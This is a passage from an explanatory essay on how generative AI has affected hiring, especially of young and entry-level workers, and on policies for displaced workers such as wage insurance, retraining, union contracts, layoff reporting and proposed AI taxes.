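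Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of how people use Anthropic's Claude to separate occupations where AI mostly does the work from those where it mostly helps a person do it. Young people's employment fell in the first group but not in the second, although the result for the second group is less clear in more recent usage records. This distinction is similar to San's between a harvester and a fertiliser.

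### Is AI the cause?

Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways. More of them require a degree and allow people to work from home, and some depend heavily on low interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether these differences could explain the gap. The table compares the growth in young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations with that in the least exposed fifth, in percentage points:

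| Differences taken into account | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

The gap changes most when the study compares occupations with similar shares of graduates. It shrinks by half or more, and the margin of error includes zero. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates in these years. But if AI mainly does the kind of work that graduates do, adjusting for education also removes part of AI's effect. The gap also appears in jobs that don't require a degree, so a bad market for graduates is a less convincing explanation on its own.

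Another weakness is the sample, because ADP's clients in the study are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. The gap is smaller in national surveys. Meng and Chen (2026) looked for the gap in public data in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*. In government records from 21 states, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell about 13 percent in exposed industries between 2022 and the end of 2025, while it rose about 9 percent in other industries. Subtracting the same gap between industries for workers aged 35 to 44 leaves a relative fall of 16 percent. In a national household survey, the relative fall is 12 percent by one method and 2 percent by another.

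The paper's strongest evidence against blaming AI is that the same calculation gives relative falls of 15 and 18 percent around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, before employers had chatbots. Young people in these industries evidently suffer whenever firms stop hiring. In the earlier slumps, older workers in exposed industries lost jobs too, whereas this time their employment seems to have risen slightly. That fits AI better than an ordinary slump, but the estimate for older workers is imprecise, and Meng and Chen conclude that they can't attribute the decline to AI.

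The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that AI is unlikely to be the main cause of rising unemployment among young graduates, because unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in exposed occupations. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because some of them do work in exposed occupations, and their employment there has fallen. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), which now includes figures for 2026, ranks occupations by how much their exposure grew as AI improved. Over three years, the number of young workers without a bachelor's degree fell about 15 percent in the quarter of occupations where exposure grew most and rose about 2 percent in the quarter where it grew least.

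Graduates who can't get into an exposed occupation usually find something else. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) measures each college major's exposure by the jobs its graduates used to take. It then follows graduates into whatever work they find, according to *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market* (Hill, 2026). After ChatGPT appeared, graduates of the most exposed majors were less likely to have a job just after college, and they earned much less. More of them worked in shops, hotels and restaurants, and fewer in information and professional services. Many later moved to better jobs, but the most exposed group had not fully caught up by the end of the study. Their earnings had also begun to weaken before ChatGPT, so AI can't explain the whole loss.

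Employers describe their hiring more positively. The Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) describes a Strada Institute survey of nearly 1,500 executives. Among those whose firms had at least explored AI, 46 percent said they hired more entry-level workers in 2025, and 13 percent said they hired fewer. The survey counts firms rather than jobs, so a few very large employers could have cut more positions than many small ones added. I would trust payroll records over executives' recollections where the two disagree.

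### What happened at firms that bought an AI assistant

Comparing occupations can't settle the matter, because too much else changed at the same time. Raymond and Dillon get closer to an answer by comparing firms. The firms they studied all already stored their code on GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and reviewed their contracts with it on a schedule set before GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, existed. A review brings together the lawyers, security staff and buyers who have to approve new software, so it is an easy time to add Copilot. A year after their review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs.

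The reviewed firms were also hiring 7.6 percent fewer technical workers. Since the review changed the decision of only about one firm in five, the effect on those firms must have been roughly five times as large. The study's estimate is a 29 percent drop in quarterly hiring, but the margin of error runs from a 61 percent drop to a 9 percent rise. The 7.6 percent figure is more reliable. Firms did not hire fewer accountants after a review, which suggests that they had not frozen all hiring.

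Junior software engineers bore most of the loss. Firms that bought Copilot because of a review hired about 40 percent fewer of them, while hiring of experienced engineers did not change. The number of people leaving or losing their jobs did not measurably increase. Dillon, who worked on the study, is employed by Microsoft, which sells Copilot, though the study's design would be hard to manipulate to get a particular result.

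In the same data, the monthly hiring rate also fell at firms that never bought Copilot, from 2.7 percent in January 2022 to 1.8 percent in December 2024. Raymond and Dillon estimate that wider economic conditions account for at least half of the fall in technical hiring after 2022. If a young programmer couldn't find a job in 2024, the cause may therefore have been AI, interest rates, or both.

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked Danish surveys about AI chatbots to official records of pay and hours. Its first version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI. Most employers encouraged staff to use chatbots and workers said they were more productive, but two years after ChatGPT's release neither pay nor hours had changed, and the study could rule out effects larger than 2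 percent. The result was the same for heavy users and for early-career jobs.

The Danish study and the Copilot study can both be right. The fall in hiring that Raymond and Dillon found equals less than 0.2 percent of an average firm's workforce per quarter, or under 1 percent a year, which is too small for the Danish study to detect across a workplace. The Danish results also stop around the end of 2024, before AI agents were common, and the gap in the ADP records has grown since then. They are good evidence that chatbots did little harm in their first two years, but they don't cover 2026.

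### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the policy group RAISE US estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report about 31.9 million actual jobs, compared with 33.4 million on the old trend, a gap of 4.5 percent. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023. The other 800,000 are jobs employers would have had to add since then to reach the trend.

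The report's researchers write that the missing workers "aren't being laid off" but were never hired. They also caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The hiring boom seems the weaker of these two explanations, because firms that overhired in 2021 would return to the trend, and it is not obvious why they would go 1.5 million below it. But the trend is only a guess at what would have happened. Critics of the tomato harvester made a similar guess when they assumed that growers would have kept employing 50,000 people.

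Finance, insurance, information and professional services produce over 40 percent of American output and have kept growing, but they have been losing jobs since late 2022, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026). Tomato workers recovered much of the work they had lost as the crop more than doubled between 1970 and 1975. Office work has had no such recovery so far, but the tomato recovery came after the harvest had mechanized, which took about as long as the four years since office jobs began to decline.

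Some employers have nearly stopped looking for beginners. In South Korea, job postings in information technology fell 43 percent between 2023 and 2024, and only 4.4 percent of them were for entry-level positions, according to *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026). Leading technology companies there used to recruit new engineers in yearly cohorts but now hire experienced people as needed. Firms that hire only experienced engineers rely on other firms to train them. By the paper's own account, nobody has shown how much of these changes is due to AI.

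### Dismissed staff, freelancers and reviewers

Few studies find that AI has led to dismissals. The main exception is a 2026 study by Hyman and others, cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. It found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in California whose jobs are exposed to AI. Raymond and Dillon cannot rule out a rise of up to about 12 percent in the number of technical workers leaving, so some firms in their sample may have let people go. Nothing yet resembles the summer of 1976, when one foreman's crews shrank from 20 people to 5.

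A client can stop using a freelancer without dismissing anybody, so freelancers felt the effects early. Four months after ChatGPT's release, the number of writing jobs on one online platform had fallen 2 percent and writers' monthly earnings had fallen 5.2 percent, according to a study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Demand for freelance writing and translation later fell sharply, while demand for machine-learning programming rose 24 percent, which was little help to translators who couldn't program. Freelancers are in much the same position as the casual dockworkers of 1960, who had no share in the settlement that protected registered men.

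Sorting on the harvester paid less than the picking it replaced. People who check AI's work have not seen a similar drop in pay so far. Humlum and Vestergaard found that Danish employers created new tasks in overseeing AI, and that workers who used chatbots tended to move into better-paid occupations, though too few did so to raise average pay. Firms that bought Copilot became choosier when hiring experienced software engineers, and their new hires had about 1.3 more years of experience and were 4.7 percentage points more likely to have a master's or doctoral degree. Checking code seems to favour people who were already well placed and to offer little to the beginners firms stopped hiring.

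### Call centres

Call centres, which were expected to be an easy target for AI, employ 5.3 percent fewer people worldwide than at their peak in December 2023, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*. Year-on-year employment growth had been positive since 2009 but has been negative in each of the last eight quarters. The decline began in rich countries at about the time AI chatbots spread. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to move with other office work, but since ChatGPT's release it has stalled or fallen while other office work has kept growing.

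The Philippine industry reports the opposite. Its contact centres and business-process firms added roughly 60,000 workers in 2025 and employed 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). These figures come from the industry's association and include much work besides answering calls. Still, a country can gain jobs while the world loses them if companies move their remaining call-centre work there to save money. Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, thinks AI is "fueling" the industry's expansion (Rogelberg, *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*).

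Growth in the amount of work may also have protected Philippine jobs. In a 2025 study, support workers with an AI assistant resolved 15 percent more issues an hour. A call centre where everyone made that gain would need 15 percent more work to keep all its staff, and 19 percent more to also expand its staff by 3.7 percent, as the Philippine industry did. Few centres can have made that gain across their whole staff in a single year, so the amount of work probably grew by less. The industry has lowered its best-case target for 2028 from 2.5 million jobs to 2.14 million, which The Straits Times regards partly as a correction of an optimistic forecast. American proposals to discourage offshoring also threaten the industry.

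When call-centre jobs disappear, workers seldom move into better-paid ones. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the call-centre workers who changed jobs went into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. Only 10.8 percent moved into technical support, software or similar jobs, where median pay was 7 to 13 percent higher. Tomato pickers were also unlikely to get the better jobs in the canneries.

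Programmers in India have not gained at the expense of those in the firms' home countries either. Raymond and Dillon found no sign that firms with Copilot moved hiring to India, where they do most of their offshore engineering. If anything, hiring slowed a little more there than at home. The firms' own governments can easily overlook the losses in India, as American officials overlooked the work that rural Mexico lost to the harvester.

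### Large firms and AI suppliers

Large firms in the study adopted Copilot faster than smaller ones. But every firm was an established company with its own software staff, and they averaged 8,000 employees, so the comparison leaves out small businesses.

A small firm has some advantages that a small tomato grower lacked. A grower with 20 acres had to buy a whole harvester, while a firm with three programmers can buy three licences. A small firm also has no procurement department, and the effect of the contract reviews shows that paperwork alone delayed adoption at many large firms. But a large firm can spread the cost of reorganizing data and systems over more staff. Nobody can yet tell from these studies whether large adopters have taken sales from smaller rivals. Raymond and Dillon warn that they may have, in which case some of the jobs lost to AI would be at firms that never used it.

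Few companies supply AI at any one time. In a 2023 survey of programmers, 56 percent regularly used GitHub's Copilot and 4.9 percent used Amazon's CodeWhisperer, its main rival for business customers. GitHub had a sales advantage because 90 of the 100 largest American companies already used its platform. A large data centre costs tens of billions of dollars, so few companies can afford to train the most capable models. Tomato growers, by contrast, could choose among at least five makes of harvester by 1965.

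But Copilot's lead did not keep competitors out. Anthropic's Claude Code and the coding tool Cursor both launched versions for large companies in the second half of 2025. Copilot itself began with an OpenAI model and later added other companies' models, so even a dominant seller of AI tools could switch suppliers. A market with few sellers can still be competitive if customers can switch easily. The market could stop being competitive if firms build their work around one company's agents and find it expensive to leave.

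### Who keeps the savings?

Falling prices suggest that AI companies are passing much of the gain to the firms that buy from them. In the earlier example of an employee answering technical questions, AI saved the employer $4.50 a question by mid-2026, and the AI company received four hundredths of a cent. The newest models cost far more to use, and AI companies may be selling some of their services at a loss, so this split may not last.

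It is much harder to tell what employers do with their savings, but they do not seem to have shared them with staff. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms changed how many people they employed but not their base pay, and the Danish study found no change in earnings. Employment of experienced workers in exposed occupations kept growing, so these workers have gained security, but their pay has not noticeably improved.

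That leaves owners and customers. TP, a large call-centre operator, aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts. If its clients can easily switch to a competitor, they should be able to negotiate lower fees, and their own customers might eventually pay less. We can't tell from the target how much of the savings will be passed on. Savings may still be small at most firms, since nine in ten executives in the four-country survey had seen no effect on productivity.

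Growers did well from the tomato harvester until prices fell, but Kim and colleagues estimate that shoppers got about two thirds of the gains. Economists could work this out because they had decades of prices for tomatoes and tomato paste. To do the same for AI, they would need to compare prices at firms that use it heavily with prices at similar firms that don't.

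## Which policies would help workers displaced by AI?

So far, AI has reduced employment mainly by leading employers to hire fewer young people, but most American programmes for displaced workers help only people who have lost a job. The best-studied of these programmes, Trade Adjustment Assistance, has taken no new workers since 2022, but it ran long enough for economists to measure how well retraining and other kinds of help work.

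### Retraining

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) began in 1962 and helped people who lost their jobs to foreign competition. It paid for training and extended their unemployment benefits for up to three years, as long as they stayed in training. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) reports that TAA spent $9.2 billion on 341,311 workers from 2009 to 2022, or about $27,000 each.

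Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, measured what workers gained from Trade Adjustment Assistance. Officials had to decide whether foreign competition had caused each layoff, and some were more lenient than others. Chance largely determined which official handled a case, so he could compare workers whom a lenient official approved with similar workers whom a strict one turned down. Over ten years, the approved workers earned about $50,000 more in total, although the yearly gain had disappeared by the end.

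Mathematica's official evaluation in 2012 was less encouraging. It found that TAA participants were still earning less than similar workers outside the programme four years after losing their jobs. But it is difficult to find people outside the programme whose prospects were equally poor, so Hyman's result is probably the better guide. Nobody made either kind of comparison for the farm workers' training programmes of the 1970s.

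Training seems to work better when it prepares people for jobs that employers in a particular industry want to fill. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed randomized trials of such programmes in fields like health care and information technology. Participants' earnings rose by 12 to 34 percent, largely because they moved into better-paid occupations. But the programmes screened their applicants, who were mostly low-paid workers rather than laid-off professionals. Some also trained people for entry-level computer support, which AI may now be taking over, so those courses might not lead to jobs today.

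### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays people whose new job pays less than their old one. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) offered it to workers aged 50 and over as an alternative to training. The government paid half the difference between the old wage and the new one for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000. Workers qualified only if the new job paid no more than $50,000 a year.

The subsidy paid half the difference between a worker's old wage, *w*₀, and a lower new wage, *w*, so the new job was worth *w* + ½(*w*₀ − *w*) to the worker. It added most to the lowest offers, which gave workers reason to search harder and accept jobs they would otherwise have refused. But they risked settling for bad jobs and staying badly paid after the subsidy ended.

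Hyman and colleagues used records of 76,500 workers to compare those who lost their jobs just after turning 50 with those who lost them just before. The rules for disability benefits also change at 50, so they subtracted the difference in outcomes between the same two age groups among workers whose TAA petitions the government had denied.

In the two years after losing their jobs, workers eligible for wage insurance were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to be working. This advantage disappeared after four years, but by then they had earned over $18,000 more, not counting the subsidy. Workers just under 50 earned an average of $68,630 over the same four years, so the gain was about a quarter. Most of it came from returning to work sooner, and the study found no sign that eligible workers took worse-paid jobs. Some supporters of wage insurance had hoped it would help people move to a different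 industry, but eligible workers were no more likely to do so.

The average recipient of wage insurance got about $5,600. The government recovered more than it spent, because eligible workers drew less in unemployment benefits and paid more tax. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), a smaller study of Virginia, suggests that wage insurance and TAA training may have similar long-run effects on jobs and earnings. If so, wage insurance is much better value than the training.

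The exact rules matter. Canada tried a more generous subsidy of 75 percent, but workers had to find full-time work within 26 weeks. Many couldn't, and the effects were modest. The American limit of $50,000 would exclude many office workers, such as a programmer whose pay fell from $120,000 to $70,000. The scheme also depends on records of both the old and new wages, which many tomato workers paid through contractors could not have supplied.

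A worker who loses a job today can't get either kind of help from TAA, because the U.S. Department of Labor has been unable to certify new workers since 1 July 2022. By March 2025, 1,147 petitions covering 192,296 workers were waiting, according to the department's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2025). In March 2026, members of the U.S. House introduced a bill to revive and widen the programme.

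### Unemployment insurance for freelancers and graduates

Freelancers whose clients switch to AI usually can't claim unemployment insurance, and neither can graduates who have never worked. The United States has temporarily covered people outside the regular system before, including farm workers starting in 1974. In March 2020, Congress created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance for the self-employed and for people whose work history was too short to qualify for regular benefits. It also covered people who were about to start a job they then lost because of the pandemic.

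States paid roughly $130 billion under this programme before it ended in September 2021. For most freelancers, they had no employer records to check, and at first they accepted applicants' own statements without proof. The Department of Labor later estimated that about 36 percent of the payments were improper, which includes fraud and honest mistakes. A permanent scheme could use tax returns instead, but these would arrive too late to help someone who lost a client last month.

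Graduates have no past earnings to check. Denmark gets around this by paying a reduced benefit to graduates who join an unemployment fund soon after finishing their studies. They don't have to show why nobody has hired them.

### What three people would receive

Suppose Congress extended TAA's wage insurance to people displaced by AI and raised unemployment benefits to 75 percent of wages for 26 weeks, as Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona proposed in September 2026, but left the other rules the same.

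A customer service worker aged 52 loses a $50,000 job to AI and spends 13 weeks looking for work before taking a job at $40,000. A freelance translator of the same age, who also earned $50,000, loses clients to AI and now earns $40,000. A graduate of 22 would have started at $50,000 but works in a shop for $30,000. The table follows all three for two years and three months:

| Person | Lost earnings | Wage insurance | Unemployment benefit |
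|---|---|---|---|
| Laid-off employee | $32,500 | $10,000 | $9,375 |
| Freelancer | $22,500 | $0 | $0 |
| Graduate | $45,000 | $0 | $0 |

The employee recovers 60 percent of the loss. A 45-year-old employee would recover only 29 percent because they would be too young for wage insurance. The graduate loses the most but gets nothing, because neither scheme can pay someone who has no earlier wage to compare with.

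Graduates would find it hard to prove that they lack a job because of AI. Nobody can say how many jobs are missing because of AI, or which applicants would have filled them. TAA's officials had trouble separating the effects of trade from those of automation even when a whole plant closed. A scheme for graduates would probably have to help all those without suitable work, whatever the reason.

### What writers, actors and dockworkers won

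Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. The writers' contract barred studios from treating AI as an author or requiring writers to use it. Michigan Public (2023) reports that 99 percent of members voted to approve the contract. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, won a rule requiring studios to get an actor's informed consent to create and use a digital replica, and to pay for it.

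Both unions agreed to new four-year contracts in 2026. The writers gained little on AI. According to the Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA*, a studio must now tell the union if it licenses scripts to train a commercial AI system, and the union can ask to discuss payment, but the contract doesn't guarantee any. The summary also mentions that the industry has shrunk and employs fewer writers. Rules about AI can do little to change that.

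The actors gained more in their new contract, which covers "synthetics," AI-generated performers who don't resemble any particular actor. Under the main rule, as summarized in the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), a studio should not put a synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. The studio has to show that a digital replica of a real actor, who would have to consent and be paid, could not do as well. It also has to notify the union and bargain with it. If the studio breaks these rules, the union can go to arbitration and ask for more than an actor would have earned in the role. Studios also can't use replicas to keep filming during a strike if the actors could have refused the work.

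Nobody knows how strict the main rule will be, because the two sides didn't define "significant additional value," according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. About 91 percent of those who voted approved the contract, but fewer than one in five members voted.

Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024 and went back to work when employers offered a 62 percent raise over six years, which takes top pay from $39 an hour to $63. The two sides then negotiated over automation until January. Ports got more freedom to bring in new technology but have to hire new workers when they do, and can't automate fully, according to an unnamed source cited by Fortune (2025). Union members approved the contract by nearly 99 percent, and it lasts until September 2030 (International Longshoremen's Association, 2025). The union represents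 more than 45,000 dockworkers, but this contract covers 24,000 of them, who handle containers at 14 ports, according to FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports*.

The 1960 West Coast agreement protected only men who were already registered. The rule on synthetic performers protects a role no matter who would have played it, so it can help an actor who has never worked before. A requirement to hire when a port adds machines should also help newcomers. Few other policies help people whom employers would otherwise never hire.

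Most office workers could not easily win such terms. Studios and port operators bargain as groups, so most competitors are bound by the same rules, and a strike can quickly stop their business. A software firm can hire fewer juniors without anybody's consent, and the people it doesn't hire can't strike.

### Reporting AI layoffs

Several bills would make employers say when AI has replaced workers. California passed the first substantial one, Senate Bill 951, which Governor Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. Employers there already had to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, and they must now add information when AI or other automation wholly or substantially caused the job losses (Xinhua, *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026). According to CalMatters' summary of the bill, this information includes which of the workers' tasks the employer will automate,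 and the state must publish totals every quarter.

In the spring, the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 951 (Reyes)* (2026) analysed an earlier draft that would also have required employers to notify the state when they stopped hiring because of AI. The final law replaced this requirement with a state study of AI and hiring, due by January 2028. California will therefore count layoffs, which have been rare, and only study the loss of entry-level jobs, which seems to be the larger problem.

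In November 2025, U.S. Senators Hawley and Warner introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*. The bill would require large companies and federal agencies to report AI's effects on their jobs every quarter. In April 2026, Warner and Senator Budd introduced a milder bill, the *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026*, that would make reporting voluntary. The Senate referred both bills to committee.

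Employer reports on layoffs caused by automation would not compensate workers, but they could help officials decide where to send money. Employers would have to report honestly, and they can usually find another reason for a layoff. New York has asked employers since March 2025 whether automation contributed to a mass layoff, and in the first few months none said that it had.

### Keeping some jobs for people

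California also restricted what AI can do in several occupations. In September 2026 Newsom signed laws that prohibit the California State University from replacing its faculty with AI and require public-school employees to be human. Businesses will have to provide a human customer service representative within 15 minutes of a request, according to the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which backed the laws. *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026) adds that lawyers can't hand core work such as drafting briefs to AI.

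These laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effects. They could protect jobs without public spending, but customers, students or taxpayers will pay if the work costs more than it would with AI. They may also protect fewer jobs than they seem to. A university that can't replace a lecturer with AI might still not hire another when the lecturer retires, and a company could presumably meet the 15-minute rule with staff in Manila.

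### Taxes and public ownership

Three bills in Congress would take money from AI companies and spend it on workers or the public. Two of them come from Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026), and the third from Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*:

| Sponsor | Source of money | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Sanders, June 2026 | A one-time tax, paid in shares, that gives the public half of each AI company with sales over $200 million | Dividends to taxpayers, education, health care, housing |
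| Representative Casar, August 2026 | A tax on tokens, the pieces of text that AI models process | Jobs in construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care |
| Senator Kelly, September 2026 | Taxes on AI use, digital advertising and "excess profits" | Higher unemployment benefits, training, small businesses |

Congress has passed none of these proposals. Representative Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) names two other House members who joined him, but neither senator had a co-sponsor in late September.

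Kelly's fund would start with $30 billion from the Treasury, to be repaid over time. Someone who earned $50,000 a year and was out of work for the full 26 weeks would get $18,750 at his 75 percent rate. If the fund paid the whole benefit, $30 billion would cover 1.6 million such people. It would cover more if it only topped up what states already pay.

A token tax would be difficult to set. A fixed tax that began at 10 percent of a token's price would equal the full price if the price fell by 90 percent. A percentage tax would avoid that but raise less per token as prices fell. Either kind would apply to AI that helps people do their jobs as well as to AI that replaces them.

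*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists many alternatives, including a tax on layoffs. Such a tax would apply well to an employer like the grower who cut his crews in 1976, but firms using AI have mostly cut hiring instead. If layoffs became more expensive, firms might hire even fewer beginners.

Public ownership would avoid having to decide who deserves help, since a graduate could receive the same dividend as a laid-off employee. But the companies that sell a technology may not keep much of the money it saves. Sales of tomato harvesters in the 1960s came to less than a third of the wages that pickers had lost by 1976, so half the manufacturers' profits would have repaid only a small part of the loss. AI companies may become far more profitable, but Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI don't yet make enough profit to owe federal corporate income tax.

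### Too little displacement, or too much?

A special programme for people displaced by AI might have few users at first. Trade Adjustment Assistance, the US programme for workers displaced by foreign trade, served only 21,286 people in 2021, and AI has caused few known layoffs so far. Officials could also struggle to determine whether each applicant lost their job because of AI, interest rates or poor management. Better unemployment insurance for everyone would help the same people without that investigation, and it would still be useful if AI's effects stayed small.

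Retraining may fail if AI keeps improving quickly, because an occupation that looks safe when a course begins may not be safe by the time it ends. Unemployment insurance and wage insurance don't require anyone to predict which jobs will last, but wage insurance helps only if displaced workers can find other jobs, even lower-paid ones.

The good results for wage insurance also come from a very small programme. Fewer than 0.3 percent of people filing new unemployment claims were eligible, so the programme hardly affected other jobseekers' chances of finding work. If millions were eligible, many would compete for the same jobs, and employers who knew the government would make up half of a pay cut might offer less. Hyman and colleagues warn that their estimate of the savings to government may not hold at that scale.

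Retraining 1.5 million people, the estimated number of missing white-collar jobs, would cost about $40 billion at TAA's cost per person. TAA spent no more than $1 billion a year even after the Great Recession, when about 200,000 workers a year were using it. The country could afford $40 billion once, but the cost would keep rising if AI displaced people in one occupation after another. Ramzanali points out that about three quarters of federal tax revenue comes from labour, so a broad fall in employment or wages would reduce the government's income just as more people needed help.
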